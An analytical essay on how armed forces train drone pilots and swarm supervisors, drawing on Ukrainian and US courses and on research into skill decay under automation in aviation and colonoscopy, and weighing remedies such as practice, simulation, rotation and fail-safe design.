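*Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) gives the best recent description of Ukrainian drone training, based on interviews with instructors, manufacturers and others in Ukraine in the third quarter of 2025. Routes into the job vary, but a typical recruit has 51 days of basic military training, then five weeks at a drone training centre. The 1st Azov Corps, a National Guard formation known for its drone units, adds three or four weeks of its own, for a total of 107 to 114 days. New pilots then shadow a team at the front.

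Only part of this time goes on learning to fly. If two-thirds of the five-week course were flying practice and software made all of it unnecessary, the recruit would save about 23 days, roughly a fifth of the total. The recruit would still have to learn to survive at the front, work with a unit and recognise what appears on the screen.

The day or less of training that CSIS reports covers only the autonomous functions, which drone schools teach alongside manual flying. Comparing it with a five-week course is like comparing learning to use a car's cruise control with learning to drive. One manufacturer in the CSIS study also says that a day is enough to learn the basic principles and that users improve with practice.

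Learning to fly takes up much of the time needed to become a good drone pilot. Jajcay questions the quality of pilots from the five-week course and says training a highly proficient one can take months. When pilots learn on the job instead, the main losses are probably crashed drones and failed missions, which don't appear in any training timetable.

Matlack and Gill report a common estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. They attribute it to Ukrainian military experts, but the interview they cite appears to be with a manufacturer's representative, who has an interest in blaming failures on users. The figure is also hard to interpret, because a mission fails without both a good pilot and a working drone.

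Their idea of skill also includes more than flying. New countermeasures can make a drone vulnerable within six months, so pilots need to keep adapting. Even instructors have to practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month. The person in charge of the shadowing stage considers it the most important part of training. That person may be biased, but shadowing is also where pilots learn how the enemy behaves, which a supervisor would need to know as much as a pilot does.

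The second premise is therefore partly true of FPV pilots. It is less true of crews who fly large drones in the same airspace as jets and helicopters, because they also have to learn air traffic control, weather and flight regulations.

### What might replace flying skill

The best-known statement of the opposing view comes from Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of US Air Force special operations, in an interview for Defense One's *'Swarm pilots' will need new tactics—and entirely new training methods* (2024). In an experiment the previous December, one crew had guided three large armed MQ-9 Reaper drones and launched a smaller drone from the air. Bauernfeind said that crews would now monitor missions instead of steering aircraft, would have to learn to think in a new way, and faced "an epic level of multitasking".

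He was forecasting how professional crews would work with expensive aircraft, so his remarks are weak evidence about a soldier with six quadcopters. But the laboratory studies described earlier support his main point. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the delay occurred because people hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, and flying one drone gives people little practice in noticing trouble on another.

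It is much less clear how long this skill takes to learn. Wing's delivery pilots needed far less help in their second simulated hour than in their first, so people may learn to run a well-designed system quickly when little goes wrong. The supervisors in the OFFSET exercise, who had to cope with many failures, had been using their interface for years. The two groups did different jobs, and neither study compared people with different amounts of training.

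Others argue that autonomy changes the expertise soldiers need without removing it. Modern War Institute's *Building the Army's Human Advantage* describes a shift from flying aircraft to supervising them, checking the software's recommendations and managing networks. The Defense Innovation Unit's acting deputy director said that autonomous vehicles are "nothing without the intelligence and experience of the operator", even while announcing a prize for software that takes orders in plain language.

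An army can reduce the skill a supervisor needs by giving the difficult work to someone else. CSIS spoke to an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, who receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute. Highly skilled analysts whom he has never met write the plan, so he needs less planning skill himself.

The US Air Force has considered a similar division for swarms. In an older proposal reported by ExecutiveGov, Colonel Brandon Baker, then in charge of the service's drone capabilities, suggested that a mission commander manage the swarm while a second person deals with faults in the network, aircraft and sensors. Neither would need both sets of skills. RUSI's commentary predicts that operators will need minimal training, but notes that each one depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, explosives, electronic warfare and engineering.

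Even if each supervisor needs more training than an operator, an army may do less training overall. Let *T* be the training time for an operator, *S* the training time for a supervisor and *R* the number of drones each supervisor controls. Supervision saves training time whenever:

*S* < *R* × *T*

Twelve FPVs need 12 pilots, whose five-week courses add up to 60 weeks. If each supervisor controls four drones, three supervisors are enough, and each could train for almost 20 weeks and still use less training time in total. That would help an army that is short of instructors, but not one that is short of suitable people. Matlack and Gill say that manufacturers already worry about the low technical skills of average recruits.

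### How armed forces select and train people now

In 2026 the US Army began turning drone work into separate careers. Its new 15X specialty merges the jobs of drone operator (15W) and drone repairer (15E). Holman (2026), writing for the Army's recruiting command, says 15X soldiers learn to build, maintain, plan for and operate drones, tasks the Army used to divide among several specialists.

The Army's drone course lasts 15 weeks, according to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army’s new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*. More than 250 soldiers had graduated by late August, and the Army plans to have 2,000 to 3,000 of them. Students train by day and night against an opposing force. The colonel in charge, Michael Gourgues, compares the training to teaching someone to use 30 different weapons instead of one rifle, so the course aims to produce soldiers who can learn a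 new drone in a few hours. When an unfamiliar drone appears online, the instructors can buy one and demonstrate it within a week or two.

About two-thirds of the first 15X soldiers will be new recruits. The Army has replaced the flight medical required for the two older jobs with a simpler physical, but recruits must be fit enough to keep up with infantry. The entry standards Nieberg describes are mainly physical, and none measures how well someone divides attention among several drones, which is what a supervisor most needs to do. A simple selection test could be to count the faults each candidate misses while watching six simulated drones.

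A soldier who can both fly and repair drones is useful to a small unit, but has less time to become expert at either. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a similar merger of jobs in Army air defence could cause burnout, and suggests treating the 15X specialty as a case study.

Special operations forces have taken a more specialised approach. On 2 October 2026, ten warrant officers completed the first course for robotics technicians (job code 390A). *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes it as a pilot programme that the rest of the Army is considering. In the 19-week course, students build drones that can navigate without satellite signals or radio, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Military Times, 2026). Graduates will program and repair drones and advise commanders on how to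 use them. A senior warrant officer said the work "cannot be an additional task" for members of a Special Forces team, who already have too much to master.

| Training | Length | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous functions, Ukraine (CSIS) | 30 minutes to one day | Autonomous targeting and navigation |
| Drone training centre, Ukraine (Matlack and Gill) | Five weeks | Flying quadcopters, reconnaissance, a first specialisation |
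| Azov Corps training (Matlack and Gill) | Three to four weeks more | Attack, reconnaissance or long-range strike |
| US Army 15X (Nieberg) | 15 weeks | Assembling, repairing and flying drones of several sizes |
| US Army 390A (Military Times) | 19 weeks | Building, programming and repairing drones, advising commanders |

None of these is a course in supervising a swarm, although parts of each would be useful for it. The American courses also suggest that the Army expects two levels of skill. All its recruits now get a basic introduction to drones, and Gourgues says that soldiers don't need the 15X specialty to fly the small ones. In his view, specialists are set apart by their ability to tell a commander how best to use drones. The basic job may become easier to enter while the specialist's job becomes harder.

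Ukraine has a formal specialty for drone crews, number 216, and civilian schools that pass a government inspection can issue the certificate for it. At the training centre Matlack and Gill describe, the General Staff sets about 70 percent of the curriculum and instructors decide the rest. Instructors should therefore find it easier to add lessons on supervising groups of drones as systems such as Pasika spread.

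The Air Force, Bauernfeind's own service, has been slower to decide what such training should contain. In July 2024, a speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage Podcast Episode 193 Transcript* said that the service's Experimental Operations Unit was starting to develop training for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inside the Air Force Plan* describes a later plan for another experimental unit, for one-way attack drones, which would still have to work out how many people it needs and how to train them.

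The Army hasn't settled on a structure either. In November 2025 it assigned an infantry battalion in Europe to test how a dedicated drone unit could operate. *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the battalion will return to its airborne infantry role after an exercise in August and September 2026. Its task was to gather lessons, so this doesn't prove the idea failed. But soldiers who go back to other duties have less reason and less time to become expert supervisors, which is why the Modern War Institute article calls for permanent careers in the field.

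### A novice and an experienced pilot with the same drones

Suppose two soldiers take turns supervising four camera drones and two attack drones in a search of six square kilometres of farmland for enemy vehicles. Both have had two days' training on the control software. One is a novice, and the other is an experienced pilot who had already spent six months flying FPVs at the front.

In a routine search, both soldiers mark the area, exclude a hamlet and require approval for every attack. Software divides the fields among four camera drones. Each drone covers a tenth of a square kilometre a minute, so the search takes 15 minutes whoever is supervising. If one battery runs low early, the software sends that drone home and divides its fields among the others, which adds a few minutes. If an army truck appears alone on a track, plainly marked and far from any house, either soldier can approve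 the attack.

The pilot might start with the tree lines, where vehicles are usually hidden, and find the truck ten minutes sooner. But if the unit only requires a complete search within 20 minutes and no strikes on the hamlet, the novice also meets the standard. The training needed for this job has fallen from weeks to days, even though the experienced pilot is still better at it.

On the next search, jamming begins in the ninth minute. Two camera drones lose contact, and the map shows a third 300 metres from where its own pictures suggest it is. At the same moment, software labels a vehicle as an armoured carrier with 91 percent confidence and prompts the supervisor to approve an attack. The vehicle will disappear under trees in 40 seconds. It is really a van evacuating villagers, and its owner has welded a steel cage over it to protect it from drones.

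The novice sees several alerts and a confident recommendation, and may approve it to get back to the lost drones. The pilot has a better chance of working out what is wrong. Both drones lost contact over the same low ground, so the pilot moves the remaining ones higher and further away. The pilot also realises that if the third drone's position is wrong, the van's may be too, and the van could be in the middle of the hamlet even though the map shows it outside the forbidden zone.

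Flying experience helps less with recognising the van. In many FPV teams the navigator finds the targets, so a pilot may have spent six months steering towards vehicles that someone else had identified. A former navigator who can't fly at all might be quicker to notice passengers carrying bags, and to insist on a second look before approving. The pilot's habits could even do harm, because someone proud of their flying may take manual control of the drifting drone and forget about the attack request.

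The novice could learn in minutes to approve no attacks while a drone's position is in doubt, and this rule would protect the villagers. But it would also stop an attack on a real armoured carrier, so the enemy could halt the whole group with a jammer. The rule reduces the skill needed to avoid a wrongful attack, but it doesn't help a novice who has to complete the mission despite the jamming.

The unit could instead let novices run routine searches and call on an experienced supervisor when something goes wrong. If five novices each need help for three minutes an hour, the supervisor is busy a quarter of the time. But if jamming hits the whole sector and all five call at once, the last one waits 12 minutes for help.

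## How hands-on competence is lost and when it is needed

A unit can keep an experienced supervisor on call only while it has people who have flown drones themselves. In the farmland example, that experience came from six months of flying FPVs at the front. An army that hands most flying to software will produce fewer such people, and those it already has will get less practice.

### Three kinds of loss

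Suppose a drone company replaces its 24 pilots with six supervisors, chosen from its best pilots and each responsible for four drones. After some months of watching software fly the drones, the supervisors become worse at flying them by hand. This loss of a trained skill through lack of use is called skill decay.

A year later, two of the six move on and recruits take their places. The recruits know the control software but have never flown a drone by hand, so they have no flying skill to lose. Some years later, the last former pilot leaves. Nobody in the company can teach manual flying or judge how well a recruit does it. If the company needs pilots again, it must first borrow or train instructors.

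*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains why skill decay is easier to deal with than other failures of learning. A drop from earlier test scores reveals the decline, which can in principle be remedied by restoring practice. A supervisor who never learned to fly has no earlier score, so the gap may stay hidden until a takeover fails. A company without instructors also has nobody to run the practice.

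### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually these are checking that the automatic system is working, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it isn't.

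Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. When a plant has to move to a new output level, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. After long monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy handling. An out-of-practice pilot who takes over a wobbling drone would have the same difficulty.

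Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators could only really gain this knowledge by acting and seeing what happened, so they would not remember classroom lessons without practice. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

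Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current situation. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it, but a supervisor who takes over a drone heading for a tree has a few seconds.

Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation, but the person taking over has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

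Suppose a supervisor's drones make 40 flights a day and one flight in 100 needs a manual takeover. The supervisor then gets some practice every two or three days on average. If better software reduces takeovers to one flight in 2,000, the average gap grows to 50 days, and the lack of practice leaves the supervisor less ready for the takeovers that are still needed.

A high control ratio partly offsets this, because a person with more drones sees more failures. Someone responsible for only four flights a day with the same improved software would wait 500 days between takeovers. Bainbridge made a similar point about plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of experience during normal work.

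She argued from experience and earlier research, and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. She also limited her argument, considering automatic shutdown the straightforward solution where shutting down is simple and cheap. This limit matters for drones because some of them can land, whereas an airliner can't stop in mid-air.

### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers have measured skill decay in many kinds of work by training people, leaving them without practice and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) reanalysed these results and found that the loss grew from almost nothing immediately after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who was average after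 training would then score below about 92 percent of freshly trained people.

The reanalysis describes the loss with this formula:

loss = *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*))

Here *A* is the eventual loss, *t* is the time since the last practice and *m* sets the speed of the loss. Half the eventual loss occurs within about 48 days for mental skills that depend on accuracy, and within about 106 days for physical skills that depend on speed. After 90 days without practice, the mental skills would have reached 73 percent of their eventual loss and the physical skills 44 percent.

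*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of skills with a physical component, found slower decay. Across 1,344 results from 457 reports, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about one standard deviation a year. On average, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. These periods can't be compared directly with the 48 and 106 days, which refer to half of the eventual loss, because people may not eventually lose everything they learned.

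The larger review suggests that drone pilots who stop flying will be noticeably less accurate within half a year. The estimate is rough because it averages many different tasks. Supervisors who occasionally take over a drone get some practice, which may slow the decay.

However, being on operations does not guarantee practice. *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011) points out that fighter pilots on a combat tour may fly uneventful patrols and use fewer of their skills than they would in peacetime training. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real.

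People are also poor judges of how much practice they need. In a survey described by General Aviation News (2026), most private pilots thought 36 to 50 hours of flying a year was enough. Earlier research found that pilots needed more than this to maintain their skill at slow flight, which they use close to the ground. Drone supervisors may not notice their flying skills declining while the software is flying, just as pilots may not notice at cruising altitude.

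### Airline pilots who supervise an autopilot

Airline pilots resemble drone supervisors more closely than people who stop work altogether do, because they keep working but leave much of the flying to software. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had practised flying on basic instruments during their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer).

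The researchers switched off different aids and counted serious errors. They also disabled the warnings that normally alert a crew to instrument failures, then made three instruments give false readings.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 1 deviation in 48 checks |
| Completing the route without the navigation computer | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one error |
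| Staying at the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 strayed by more than 300 feet |
| Flying with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 triggered a stall warning |

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact but were worse under pressure. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, flying by hand with the flight director on, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 checks.

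The more serious problems involved thinking. Without the navigation computer, six pilots failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. When instruments failed, almost all the pilots said that something was wrong, but many didn't find out what. All five pilots who failed to compare the faulty altimeter with the others strayed from their altitude.

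About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following what the automation was doing, and so had lost practice. But pilots who find it hard to concentrate might do worse in a simulator for that reason alone.

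Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks years earlier, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did test people twice. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, as had other mental skills.

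A former FPV pilot might therefore still steer fairly well after months as a supervisor, but take longer to work out why two drones' position readings conflict. The result for hand-eye skills may be too optimistic for FPV pilots, because FPV drones are much less stable than an airliner. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots also still flew by hand at least sometimes with the flight director on, while a supervisor may not touch the controls for months.

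The result does not cover supervisors who never learned to fly. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume thorough early training and might not hold if airlines reduced it. Even trained pilots' skills were only *mostly intact*. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* cites research in which recent hand-flying predicted airline pilots' manual performance far better than total experience did.

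### Doctors who use detection software

A drone supervisor also has to judge what appears in a video, as a doctor does during a colonoscopy. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy and used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

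This looks like rapid deskilling, but other explanations are possible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. Patients in the two periods differed, the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. The centres also did nearly twice as many examinations in the later period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list.

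Another reason for caution is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still lower than the unaided rate before the software was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline in unaided examinations, but they could not rule out every other difference.

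Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such decline in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The researchers counted those in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Unaided, while still using it on other days | Unaided, after its removal |
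|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Pedersen, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not tested | 27.2% |
| Pedersen, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not tested | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group.

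Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. They may have come to rely on it and searched less carefully without it, a habit that could disappear once the software was permanently removed. If so, a supervisor who suddenly has to judge a target unaided resembles the Polish doctors, while one who goes back to piloting for several months resembles the Norwegian ones.

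Both studies are better evidence about recognising targets than about flying. The doctors kept steering the camera and examining the picture themselves, while a drone supervisor stops steering. A drone pilot's manual skill could therefore decline even if the doctors' skill did not.

Software may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with detection software later got better results. With so few doctors, individual talent could explain the difference. The trainees also did the examinations themselves, so their success doesn't suggest that recruits can learn to fly drones by watching software do it.

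### What is known about drone crews

A limited search found no study that tested drone operators' flying before and after they became supervisors. Roberts described the nearest evidence, a survey of US Army drone operators, in *Small UAS Human Factors Study*, an undated article in *Army Aviation*. Researchers from the University of South Dakota questioned soldiers in an infantry brigade who flew two kinds of reconnaissance drone, the small Raven and the larger Shadow.

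Most Raven operators were infantrymen who flew as an extra duty. Their two-week course was supposed to include five hours of flying, but they averaged two or three. About 85 percent had not flown a Raven in more than 180 days. Of those operators, 77 percent thought they still met the Army's rules on recent flying or didn't know such rules existed.

| | Raven | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Average flights per operator | 9.6 | 66.8 |
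| Operators' confidence that they could fly today without incident | 62% | 84% |
| Their supervisors' confidence in them | 51% | 92.5% |

These are opinions, and nobody tested how well the soldiers flew. The Raven operators had also flown much less to begin with, so their low confidence may reflect skill they never had as much as skill they lost. Judging by the percentages, as few as 22 operators and 14 supervisors answered some questions.

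Units also lose experience when trained operators leave. In the survey, Raven supervisors reported that 60 percent of operators stayed in the unit for less than a year after their course. Of ten trained soldiers, four would remain after a year, and fewer than two after another year at the same rate. A unit that stopped training pilots could therefore run out of potential instructors long before the pilots themselves forgot how to fly.

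### When manual flying works as a fallback

Armies could accept these losses if supervisors never needed to fly. The usual objection, that someone must be able to take over when the software fails, is less persuasive for a swarm than for a single aircraft.

Suppose a fault disables the navigation software on 50 drones. The radio still works, and the drones can circle for 20 minutes. A skilled supervisor who needs five minutes to fly each one home can save four, or 8 percent of the swarm. In a swarm of ten, those four would be 40 percent. If the drones can't circle by themselves, the supervisor will probably save only one from either swarm. Pilots in Lasar's Group can take over several bombers by hand because the bombers arrive at different times.

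A takeover also needs a working link, so jamming can defeat manual control and leave the autonomy working.

| What fails | What the drone can do by itself | What a skilled pilot can add |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation, with the radio still working | Navigate by camera, if equipped, or circle | Steer by video, one drone at a time |
| The radio link, with onboard navigation still working | Continue, return or land | Nothing until the link returns |
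| Both | Follow a simple fallback instruction | Nothing until the link returns |
| Target recognition | Continue towards the wrong target | Stop the attack, which takes judgement more than flying skill |
| One drone's compass or autopilot | Perhaps land | Perhaps fly it home |

Emergency flying skill is therefore most useful when the radio works, only a few drones are in trouble and at least one of them is worth saving. A heavy bomber or a relay drone that links the rest of the group might be worth saving, but a cheap FPV usually would not be, especially if the supervisor had to neglect nine other drones to do it.

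Jamming doesn't affect fibre-optic drones, but each one needs its own operator, so a supervisor can't switch a whole radio-controlled swarm to fibre-optic control in an emergency. A unit that wants fibre-optic drones as a backup has to bring both the drones and their pilots.

Manual flying may matter more as a fallback over weeks or months. If the enemy learns to fool a swarm's recognition software, the unit may have to return to one pilot per drone until developers fix the problem. The company with six supervisors and 24 drones could then fly no drones if the supervisors had never learned to pilot them. If all six were still good pilots, it could fly six drones at a time and would need 18 more pilots to fly all 24.

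This is a realistic danger because new countermeasures appear so quickly in Ukraine. Former pilots would have at least a few days to refresh their skills, but new pilots would need the five-week course and time at the front. A unit without instructors would take longer still. For this kind of fallback, preserving the ability to train pilots matters more than keeping every supervisor in perfect practice.

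### What flying may teach a supervisor

Having flown drones might improve a supervisor's decisions even if they never take the controls. A former pilot knows how a loaded drone behaves in wind. For example, a drone that flies at 15 metres a second in still air travels over the ground at 20 with a tailwind of 5 metres a second. Flying home against the same wind, it travels at only 10, so the return takes twice as long. Good planning software allows for this, but a supervisor whose own drone once ran out of battery on the way home is more likely to notice when a plan doesn't.

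Flying may also help a supervisor recognise faults, as in the farmland example, and predict what a drone will do next. This fits Bainbridge's view that people gain such knowledge by acting and seeing the result.

Evidence from airline pilots suggests that fault diagnosis needs regular practice, but also shows that thousands of hours in the air don't guarantee skill at it. Everyone in Casner's experiment had far more flying experience than an army could give its drone supervisors, and many still mishandled false readings. Flying may therefore not be the most efficient way to learn to handle faults in a group of drones.

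To test whether supervisors need to learn to fly drones by hand, an army could divide recruits into three groups and give each the same amount of extra training. One group would fly by hand, another would practise with simulated faults, and the third would supervise ordinary missions. All three would then supervise the same drones through jamming and false position reports. If the group that flew did no better than the group that practised with faults, the case for teaching every supervisor to fly would be weak.

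### Remedies

Most remedies restore practice or keep experienced people in the unit. A design that fails safely reduces the need for their skill instead.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual flying | Decay in trained pilots | Time, crashes and cover for the supervisor's drones | Recent practice predicts airline pilots' performance |
| Simulated failures | Decay and lack of training in fault diagnosis | Keeping the scenarios varied and up to date | Mixed, from aviation |
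| Rotation between supervising and piloting | Decay, and loss of instructors; also lack of flying training, if recruits take a pilot's course | Extra people | Indirect |
| A reserve of specialist pilots | Loss of instructors and of the ability to return to manual flying | Extra people, who also need regular work | Reasoning only |
| Designs that fail safely | None of the losses, but less need for a pilot | Abandoned missions and lost drones | Reasoning only |

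Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If six supervisors each flew for an hour a week, this would take only six hours in total, but a colleague would have to watch four extra drones during each session. The flying should also be difficult enough to keep skills sharp. Casner and colleagues thought that steering by hand while following a flight director probably did too little to maintain pilots' instrument skills. For drone supervisors, sufficiently difficult practice would mean flying without automatic targeting, and sometimes without satellite navigation.

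Units shouldn't leave manual flying practice to personal choice. Researchers have described how pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, rely more on the automation and so get even less practice. Some workers instead choose manual control when they can. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present. But a swarm supervisor who took manual control could fly only one of the drones.

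Simulators let people practise failures without losing drones. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast reactions required a realistic one. A laptop exercise may therefore be enough to teach a supervisor to compare two position reports, but not to fly the last seconds of an FPV attack.

The choice of failures to practise matters too. Airline pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's experiment than those who didn't. The researchers suspected that the training covered only a few familiar failures. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, such as how to narrow down a cause, instead of a fixed response to each fault.

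Rotation and a specialist reserve can require the same number of people. If supervisors spend one month in four as pilots, a company needs eight people to have six supervising and two flying at any time. It could instead keep six permanent supervisors and two permanent pilots. Rotation gives all eight people recent flying experience, while permanent pilots would probably become better flyers and instructors.

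Whether a unit should keep two excellent pilots or eight competent ones depends on what it expects to go wrong. Two excellent pilots are more useful if the unit sometimes has to rescue a valuable drone or make a difficult strike. But if it may have to return to manual flying altogether, eight competent pilots are more useful because they can fly eight drones at once. Both groups need real missions, since pilots who only wait for emergencies will lose their skill too. They should also teach, so that the unit can replace them when they leave.

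Of these remedies, only a design that fails safely still works when no pilot can reach the drone. The drone might circle, return, land in a chosen place or break off its attack. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to recover. A drone should therefore warn the supervisor and stop looking for targets when its position estimate becomes unreliable, instead of continuing to use that estimate.

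Failing safely is harder for an armed drone than for a factory, since landing can leave explosives in a village or let the enemy capture the drone. Landing also rewards the enemy for jamming. For a cheap reconnaissance drone, these drawbacks will often matter less than the burden of keeping every supervisor ready to fly it.

Whatever remedies an army chooses, it should test pilots' hands-on skills before they become supervisors and every few months afterward, with the usual aids switched off. The tests would show each unit when its people need more practice. They would also provide the before-and-after comparison that drone research lacks, but only if the army starts while it still has plenty of pilots to test.
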